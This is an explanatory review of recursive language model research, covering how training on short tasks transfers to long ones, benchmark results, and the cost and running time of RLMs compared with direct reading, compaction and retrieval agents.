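In the May 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues also trained an RLM with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring ones. The task was MRCR v2, in which the model has to find one reply among several to nearly identical requests.

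The team used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-5 is likely to be. They trained it for 150 steps on conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two needles, and the model made four attempts at each question. Every 50 steps, they tested it on conversations with eight needles and 512,000 to a million tokens, at least eight times as long as any in training.

The results chart also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's model with a million-token window. This is the paper's only comparison with such a model, and it is uneven. The team had trained the RLM, but not Gemini, on this task. The RLM could also run Python, while Gemini had to read the whole conversation.

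MRCR is also unusually well suited to a program, because the same few lines of Python can find the right reply with two needles or eight, and in 50,000 tokens or a million. Learning to write this code is useful, but it doesn't show that an RLM reads long texts better than Gemini. Giving Gemini the same REPL would be a fairer test. Models that read the text directly have also improved since then, and GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores are nearly perfect.

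Khattab described the result more broadly in the MIT profile by Woods. He said that a conventional model trained on two needles fails at eight, but an RLM "extrapolates perfectly on the tasks that we've tried."

### Training on short tasks

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this claim on more tasks in November. They started from what they call the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab describe it as the idea that people underestimate language models because they use the models in ways that hold them back.

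The November paper turns this into a hypothesis about training. A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble those it has learned to handle, which researchers call "in-distribution". An ordinary agent's history keeps growing, so a long task eventually produces an input unlike anything from training. An RLM can split the same task into short calls that are each "locally in-distribution", even though the whole task may be new. If so, training on short tasks should be enough for long ones, because a loop that labels 800 lines in batches also works for 6,000.

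To test this, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They trained and tested it in four setups, with the model reading the input directly, in a coding agent called Pi, in an RLM without sub-calls and in an ordinary RLM. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training on all six tasks together. The last three rows show tests with new subject matter.

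| Test | Reading directly | Pi | RLM without sub-calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 2–4 million tokens | 0 → 1 | 13 → 33 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million | 8 → 8 | 17 → 12 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBenchPro, 256,000 | 30 → 37 | 29 → 20 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG, 256,000 | 32 → 32 | 20 → 20 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 24 → 28 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
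| Ada-LEval, 128,000 | 28 → 36 | 6 → 10 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |
| OOLONG with spam labels | 32 → 36 | 26 → 46 | 36 → 4 | 36 → 56 |
| OBLIQ-Bench, math | 22 → 23 | 2 → 6 | 15 → 14 | 12 → 30 |
| OBLIQ-Bench, chat transcripts | 4 → 8 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 7 | 7 → 19 |

After training, the RLM has the highest score on every test. Its largest leads over reading directly are on MRCR and GraphWalks, but these need the most caution. The model's own window is about 262,000 tokens. The team extended it with a technique called YaRN, but the model still scored zero on every MRCR conversation longer than 2 million tokens. Both tasks can also be solved with plain code, which is why the RLM without sub-calls improved so much on them too.

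OOLONG is better evidence for the hypothesis because the file fits in the model's window, plain code can't label the questions, and only the RLM improved. The RLM's 28-point lead over the trained direct reader is about three standard errors, though the questions may again come from very few files. Its lead is 47 points on OOLONG-Pairs, but only about one standard error on Ada-LEval, where the model picks the best answer from a long list of candidates. On LongBenchPro the two are effectively tied.

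The OOLONG-Pairs row also casts doubt on GPT-5's earlier score of 0.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, scored 24 at the same length by reading the file directly, before any training. Unless the two teams scored answers differently, GPT-5 probably failed more because it didn't write out the list than because it misread the file.

Pi may have scored low partly because it could read only 6 kilobytes of a file at a time on most tasks, while the RLM could print 20,000 characters at a time. The team also found that Pi learned habits that fail on longer inputs, such as writing long intermediate lists by hand.

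Two further checks support the explanation. The RLM's root model wrote similar code on short and long versions of a task, and its sub-calls labeled OOLONG lines about as accurately in both. The team also repeated the training without long instructions on how to divide up work. The results hardly changed except on MRCR, where the model learned a method that didn't carry over to longer inputs.

### Harder tasks and RLM-27B

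Training on the six short tasks helped much less on the eight difficult benchmarks. The average rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B. For the weaker model, this raised the RLM's average to 22.3, almost exactly what the same model scored by reading the input directly without training.

Training also changed how often the two models made sub-calls. Qwen3-30B-A3B made fewer and relied more on code, while Qwen3.8-27B went from 87 per run to 214.

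To get larger gains, the team built practice tasks for each of the eight benchmarks. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from the benchmark and some recorded RLM runs, and had it work out a program for solving such tasks. Opus then created tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For BrowseComp-Plus, the new content was an invented encyclopedia with 1,000 towns and about 5,900 people. A script answered the sub-calls there by looking up stored answers, with some deliberate errors, so the root model could practice without the expense of real calls.

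The team generated 8,015 root-model runs on such tasks, with the program as a hint, plus 1,465 sub-call runs for one benchmark. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate these runs. The trained model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, 26.9% higher than the 46.1 that Qwen3.8-27B averaged in the same RLM before this training. The share of runs with sub-calls rose from 43% to 97%, and the average number of turns per run fell from 18 to between 6 and 7.

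The score on LooGLE v2, a set of questions about very long documents, rose from 51.4 to 82.0, but the score on BrowseComp-Plus rose only from 64.8 to 64.9.

This is good evidence that training can make a model much better at running an RLM on a known type of task, but weaker evidence of general skill, because the team designed the practice tasks around the test benchmarks. Some of the improvement also came from Opus, a stronger model that supplied the methods. When Qwen3.8-27B practiced on the same kinds of tasks by reinforcement learning, without hints, its average rose by 6.8 points, about half as much.

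### Can the wrong method carry over?

The claims about transfer first appeared in a blog post by Zhang. In *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, Hurley (2026) reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the positive result with Qwen3-4B. Training the model on 32,000-token OOLONG files improved its results on 256,000-token files and on the spam version.

In August, Hurley tested whether training could do harm by teaching a model to split a text into chunks and add up the results even when adding is wrong. In one task, the model had to count the emails that met a condition, so adding the chunk totals gave the right answer. In the other, it had to count the different people who sent emails. If Alice and Bob appear in the first chunk and Alice, Bob and Carol in the second, adding gives five people instead of three.

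Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version trained to work as an RLM, using 13 matched pairs of email and people tasks. Training appeared to hurt results on the people tasks relative to the email tasks by 8 points in one run and 46 points in another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's chance choices. Most of the 46 points came from better results on the email tasks rather than worse results on the people tasks. The two versions also double-counted equally often, in 2 of 13 tasks in the first run and 1 of 13 in the second. Hurley calls the test inconclusive, partly because it did not establish whether the trained model treated the two kinds of task as alike.

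The November results include a clearer case of a harmful habit, in the version without sub-calls rather than the ordinary RLM. After training, that version's scores fell from 14 to 0 on the long OOLONG files and from 36 to 4 on the spam version. Its software didn't trim printed output, so the model may have learned to print the whole file. That works with the 32,000-token files used in training, but a file four or eight times longer can overflow the context window.

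## Cost and running time

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues changed their description of the RLM's cost from "comparable (or cheaper)" to "comparable". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, published in June 2026, still describes a recursive GPT-5-mini as beating GPT-5 "while being cheaper per query". But GPT-5-mini costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5, so that comparison doesn't show that the method itself saves money.

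### Average cost per question

The table gives the average cost per question, in dollars, that Zhang and colleagues report. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cost varies from question to question.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.13 ± 0.07 | – | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| RLM with GPT-5 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
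| The same without sub-calls | 0.18 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.42 | 0.69 ± 1.16 |
| CodeAct with GPT-5 (BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 1.20 | 0.61 ± 1.06 | 0.75 ± 0.43 |
| Compaction agent with GPT-5 | 1.31 ± 1.46 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 0.13 ± 0.08 | – | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| RLM with Qwen3-Coder | 0.92 ± 1.23 | 0.84 ± 0.63 | 0.61 ± 0.49 | 1.02 ± 0.52 |
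| Compaction agent with Qwen3-Coder | 1.26 ± 1.50 | 8.98 ± 2.12 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |

With GPT-5, the RLM cost three times as much as direct reading on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. Both differences are more than two standard errors. On CodeQA the RLM was two cents cheaper, a difference of about one standard error. The claim that RLMs cost less than a standard prompt is therefore wrong on average for two of the three tasks GPT-5 could attempt.

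The CodeQA cost comparison may favor GPT-5 more than it appears to. The table lists no cost for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where every input was too long, so its CodeQA average probably also excludes the repositories that were too long, whereas the RLM's $0.11 covers all 50.

With GPT-5, the RLM's cost can fairly be called "comparable" to that of direct reading. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM cost about 7 times as much as direct reading on CodeQA, 10 times as much on OOLONG and 20 times as much on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder makes far more sub-calls than GPT-5, and it answers them itself instead of passing them to a cheaper model.

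Running GPT-5 alone cost slightly more on OOLONG-Pairs than on OOLONG, although the OOLONG-Pairs input is a quarter as long. At launch, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. Reading 32,000 tokens cost $0.04, and the other $0.12 was for around 12,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. A list of 8,515 pairs would need several times as many output tokens, so GPT-5 may have scored near zero partly because it didn't write the lists out.

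The RLM was cheaper than CodeAct on both OOLONG benchmarks. CodeAct sends the whole input to the model again at every step. Reading an OOLONG file once costs about $0.14, so CodeAct's average of $0.61 equals a little over four readings. An RLM resends only the root model's own code and the trimmed output of that code.

Sub-calls sometimes save money too. On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM cost $0.33 with them and $0.69 without, because GPT-5-mini did reading that GPT-5 would otherwise have done at five times the price.

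Zhang and colleagues also write that RLMs are up to three times cheaper than the compaction agent. But in their GPT-5 results, the RLM was on average 12 times cheaper on CodeQA and more expensive on the other three benchmarks.

Training also lowers the cost. On OOLONG, Qwen3-8B averaged $0.19 per question as an RLM before training and $0.04 after, and the cost at least halved on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better decisions and fewer mistakes.

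Other teams' figures are in the same range. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports $0.29 per question for an RLM with GPT-5 on LongBench v2's multi-document questions. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) tests a variant that starts a fresh root model several times, using GPT-5-mini on the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. The variant cost $0.44 per question, compared with $0.14 for the plain model. Both amounts look too high for the token counts in the same table, but the ratio of about three is plausible and matches the original result on OOLONG.

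### The price of reading everything

On BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang and colleagues had no measured cost for a model reading the full input directly, so they estimated it. At GPT-5-mini's input price of $0.25 per million tokens, reading 6 to 11 million tokens would cost $1.50 to $2.75, compared with the RLM's average of $0.99. The same calculation for GPT-5 uses a price of $1.25 per million tokens.

| Model | 6 million tokens | 8.3 million (query 74) | 11 million tokens |
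|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | $1.50 | $2.08 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5 | $7.50 | $10.38 | $13.75 |

GPT-5's OOLONG runs cost $0.14 for 131,000 tokens, or about $1.07 per million. That is slightly below the list price, perhaps because the files are shorter than their nominal length or because OpenAI discounted repeated text.

The estimate is hypothetical, since neither model accepts 6 million tokens in a single prompt, and it excludes the cost of generating the answer. It is still a reasonable lower limit for any method that has one of these models read every document, and it is cautious because it uses the cheaper model's price. The RLM would be roughly 8 to 14 times cheaper than having GPT-5 read everything.

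The RLM saves money by not reading most of the text. The run on query 74, the stew question, cost $0.079, less than 1% of the cost of reading the same documents with GPT-5. That run was unusually cheap, at about a twelfth of the RLM's average cost on this benchmark. By contrast, the run on the 900,000-token code repository cost $0.27. Reading the repository once with GPT-5-mini would cost $0.225, so the total is about what one would expect if sub-calls read all of it and GPT-5 coordinated them.

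A buyer would be more interested in the alternatives that actually ran. The BM25 agent averaged $0.71 per question and the compaction agent $0.57, both less than the RLM. The RLM without sub-calls was cheapest, at $0.44. Dividing by accuracy gives the cost of each correct answer:

| System with GPT-5 | Cost per question | Accuracy (%) | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM | $0.99 | 91.3 | $1.08 |
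| RLM without sub-calls | $0.44 | 88.0 | $0.50 |
| Compaction agent | $0.57 | 70.5 | $0.81 |
| BM25 agent | $0.71 | 51.0 | $1.39 |

Sub-calls added $0.55 per question, or about $82 over the 150 questions. With them, the RLM answered five more questions correctly, at a cost of $16.50 for each extra correct answer, though the difference may be due to chance. For search on this scale, an RLM without sub-calls seems to be better value.

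The compaction agent was cheap only because GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries. With Qwen3-Coder writing them, compaction cost $8.98 per question, nearly 16 times as much. Zhang and colleagues say that on 20 sample questions, the agent did about as well with GPT-5-nano as with GPT-5. If that holds for the full set, using the cheaper model accounts for little of the agent's lower accuracy. With GPT-5-nano, the cost varied little between questions, with a standard deviation of $0.10, because the agent reads every document whatever the question is.

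### A cheap median and an expensive mean

On CodeQA, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs combined, the median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, according to Zhang and colleagues. Unlike the mean, the median doesn't depend on how much the most expensive runs cost.

A well-organized run can easily cost less than direct reading. Suppose sub-calls to GPT-5-mini read an OOLONG file once, for $0.03. GPT-5 takes five turns, starting with 3,000 tokens of instructions and adding 2,000 tokens of code and printout per turn. It reads 3,000 + 5,000 + 7,000 + 9,000 + 11,000 = 35,000 tokens, for $0.04. The whole run costs about $0.08 plus output, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

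In some runs, the root model makes one sub-call per line, or labels the whole file again to check its result. In the failed OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder repeated its work five times, and the run cost $1.12. Reading the input directly would have cost about $0.05. The run's cost was close to the average of $1.02 for that model and benchmark.

On OOLONG, the RLM's cost per run has a mean of $0.43 and a standard deviation of $0.85, about twice the mean. Costs can't be negative, so a few runs must have been very expensive. For example, 44 runs at $0.12 and 6 at $2.73 would give the same mean and standard deviation as the 50 real runs. In that case, the median would be $0.12, less than GPT-5's average of $0.14, but the six expensive runs would account for three quarters of the total cost. GPT-5 alone has a standard deviation of only $0.02 because it reads the file once and answers.

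Zhang and colleagues also chart the 95th percentile of cost, which one run in 20 exceeds. The RLM's cost rises sharply at that percentile, and many of its outlying runs cost far more than any direct reading. Costs on OOLONG-Pairs are less skewed, so even a typical run there was probably more expensive than direct reading.

The median is a fair guide to the likely price of a single question, but the total for thousands of questions depends on the mean. A thousand questions like those in OOLONG would cost about $430 with the RLM and $140 with GPT-5 alone, even if most individual RLM runs cost less than those with GPT-5 alone.

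### Running time

In the original experiments, each sub-call had to finish before the next one could start. Zhang and colleagues report that this made RLMs slow, especially compared with the base model, and was the main cause of some extremely long runs. They give running times only in charts and warn that these depend heavily on the machine, the provider's response time and the way the software makes its calls.

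In Wang's reproduction, DeepSeek v3.2 took an average of 3.6 seconds on S-NIAH when answering directly, 89.3 seconds as an RLM at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 at depth 2 had the slowest average, 545.5 seconds, or about nine minutes. The extra time did not improve accuracy, because both models had already answered every question correctly when answering directly.

DeepSeek's time almost quadrupled from depth 1 to depth 2, even though its token use fell from about 25,200 to 20,100 per question, so more text doesn't explain the longer times. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, it took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens. Wang blames chains of sub-calls that kept checking answers the model already had. Waiting for the provider may have added to the delay, and each average comes from a single pass over 20 questions, but a slowdown of almost 100 times is too large for these problems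 to explain.

In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) timed RLMs built on nine open models, with inputs of mostly 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The RLMs took 2.5 to 30 times as long as direct reading. The table shows average seconds per question for four of the models and includes the team's own variant, λ-RLM.

| Model | Reading directly | RLM | λ-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 269.5 | 65.3 |
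| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 229.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8 | 128.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 44.9 | 112.4 | 34.9 |

The smallest models read fastest but were the slowest as RLMs, presumably because they wrote more faulty code and needed more turns. These figures may be unreliable, because three of the accuracy scores for Qwen3-235B (44.0 and 56.5 on OOLONG and 24.0 on CodeQA) are identical to the original paper's scores for GPT-5, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

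Direct reading also causes a delay, because a model generates text more slowly when its context is long. In tests on several open models, *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the time per output token roughly doubled over the range of lengths measured. An RLM avoids this by keeping its contexts short, but a doubling is small compared with the slowdowns above.

### Parallel calls, limits and timeouts

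Most sub-calls don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. MIT's *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* software now has a function that sends a list of prompts together, with a limit on how many run at once. DSPy's *RLM*, a version in an open-source framework for building programs around language models, runs eight at a time. If the eight batches that took 77 seconds in the failed Qwen3-Coder run had run at the same time, they would have taken about as long as the slowest one, perhaps 10 seconds, at the same cost.

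An RLM's turns must run in order, because each depends on the result of the last, and this limits how much time parallel calls can save. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) estimates the effect of sequential steps in a different kind of system, which scores research papers. Two preparatory steps take 28 seconds, and scoring takes 25.4 seconds per paper. Five papers therefore take about 155 seconds in sequence and 53 in parallel, a speed-up of 2.9 times rather than 5. The estimates leave out queues and providers' rate limits.

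Limiting the number of model calls helps control both cost and running time. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) notes that the original software had no budget for these calls. It added one for its tests, with a running count of the calls left and an instruction to finish when the budget was nearly gone. DSPy allows 50 sub-calls and 20 turns by default, and counts each prompt in a parallel list as a separate sub-call. If the model exceeds the budget, it gets an error message suggesting that it finish the task in ordinary Python.

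The default cap of 50 calls prevents the most expensive runs but can also prevent careful reading. Labeling all 3,182 questions in an OOLONG file within that cap means labeling about 64 questions per call. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls in the OOLONG runs it got right, so the cap would have stopped many of them partway.

Timeouts limit how long the code itself runs, which a cap on calls doesn't do. One session type in MIT's RLM software can now cut off any block of code that runs too long. Alizadeh and colleagues limited each step to 600 seconds and each run to 30 steps. With GPT-5, their ordinary RLM scored within about 5 points of the original on all three benchmarks they used, so limits of this kind need not reduce accuracy much. These limits are loose, though, since they allow a run to take up to five hours.

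A run that hits a limit also needs a way to return an answer. When a DSPy run uses up its turns, a final model call reads the run's history and extracts the best answer it can. This gets some value from the money already spent, but it might not have recovered the answer in the failed Qwen3-Coder run, because the long list of pairs was in a variable, not in the history.

Roy and colleagues' λ-RLM replaces the code that the model writes in an ordinary RLM with a fixed plan. The model first identifies the type of task, and the software then selects a plan built from a few tested operations, such as splitting the text, applying the model to each piece and merging the results. λ-RLM was 3 to 4 times faster than the ordinary RLM on average, and slightly faster than direct reading on the two largest models.

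A fixed plan also makes the cost predictable. If the software keeps halving a text of n tokens until every piece has at most τ tokens, it needs d halvings and makes N model calls, where

d = ⌈log₂(n / τ)⌉ and N = 2^d + 1

The extra call identifies the task. For an OOLONG file of 131,000 tokens split into pieces of at most 16,000, n / τ is 8.2, so d is 4 and the run makes 17 calls. An ordinary RLM might make 10 calls or 3,000, and nobody can know the number beforehand. λ-RLM is more predictable but less flexible. On CodeQA, where the best approach varies between repositories, the ordinary RLM was more accurate with four of the nine models.

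### Repeated questions and newer prices

In the published averages, each question is priced separately. Someone with many questions about the same file may pay much less, because providers often discount text that repeats the beginning of a recent request. If repeated text cost a tenth of the usual price, reading an OOLONG file with GPT-5 would cost $0.16 for the first question and under $0.02 for each of the next 24, an average of about $0.02. The RLM's $0.43 would be around 20 times that.

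An RLM can also reuse work, because its software has an option to keep a session open between questions. If the labels from the first question stay in a variable, a few lines of code could answer many later questions at almost no extra cost. The benchmarks start a new session for each question, so they don't measure this saving either.

Reusing a search index favors retrieval in the same way. On BrowseComp-Plus, the BM25 agent cost $0.28 less per question than the RLM, so an index that cost $28 to build would pay for itself after 100 questions, if the lower accuracy were acceptable. Simple RAG is cheaper still, which makes it the most economical choice when one search finds the answer. In a comparison of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports an average of $0.118 per question for reading about 248,000 tokens directly, and less than $0.005 for reading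 only the roughly 8,500 tokens that a search selected.

Prices have also changed since 2025. The same study's June 2026 figures imply an input price of $0.75 per million tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, three times GPT-5-mini's. Reading a whole BrowseComp-Plus collection with the newer model would cost $4.50 to $8.25. OpenAI's larger models still cost more per token than its smaller ones, according to an explanation Willison quoted in October, so pairing an expensive root model with a cheap reader still makes sense.

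The table below shows only the input cost of one OOLONG question at the GPT-5.4-mini rate, with the same model as root and reader. Each sub-call includes 150 tokens of instructions. The root model's history grows as in the earlier example, over five turns in most rows and 11 in the run that repeats its work.

| Method | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file directly | 131,000 | $0.10 |
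| RLM, 100 lines per sub-call | 171,000 | $0.13 |
| RLM, one line per sub-call | 643,000 | $0.48 |
| RLM, 100 lines per sub-call, whole file labeled five times | 822,000 | $0.62 |

The careful run costs about 30% more than direct reading because a model still has to read every line once. Sending one line per sub-call is expensive because the instructions are longer than the line itself, and the model reads them 3,182 times. Counting output would raise the cost in every row, and the RLM's would rise more because its sub-calls have to write a label for each line. At these prices, the RLM saves money only when the root model can leave most of the text unread or hand the reading to a cheaper model.
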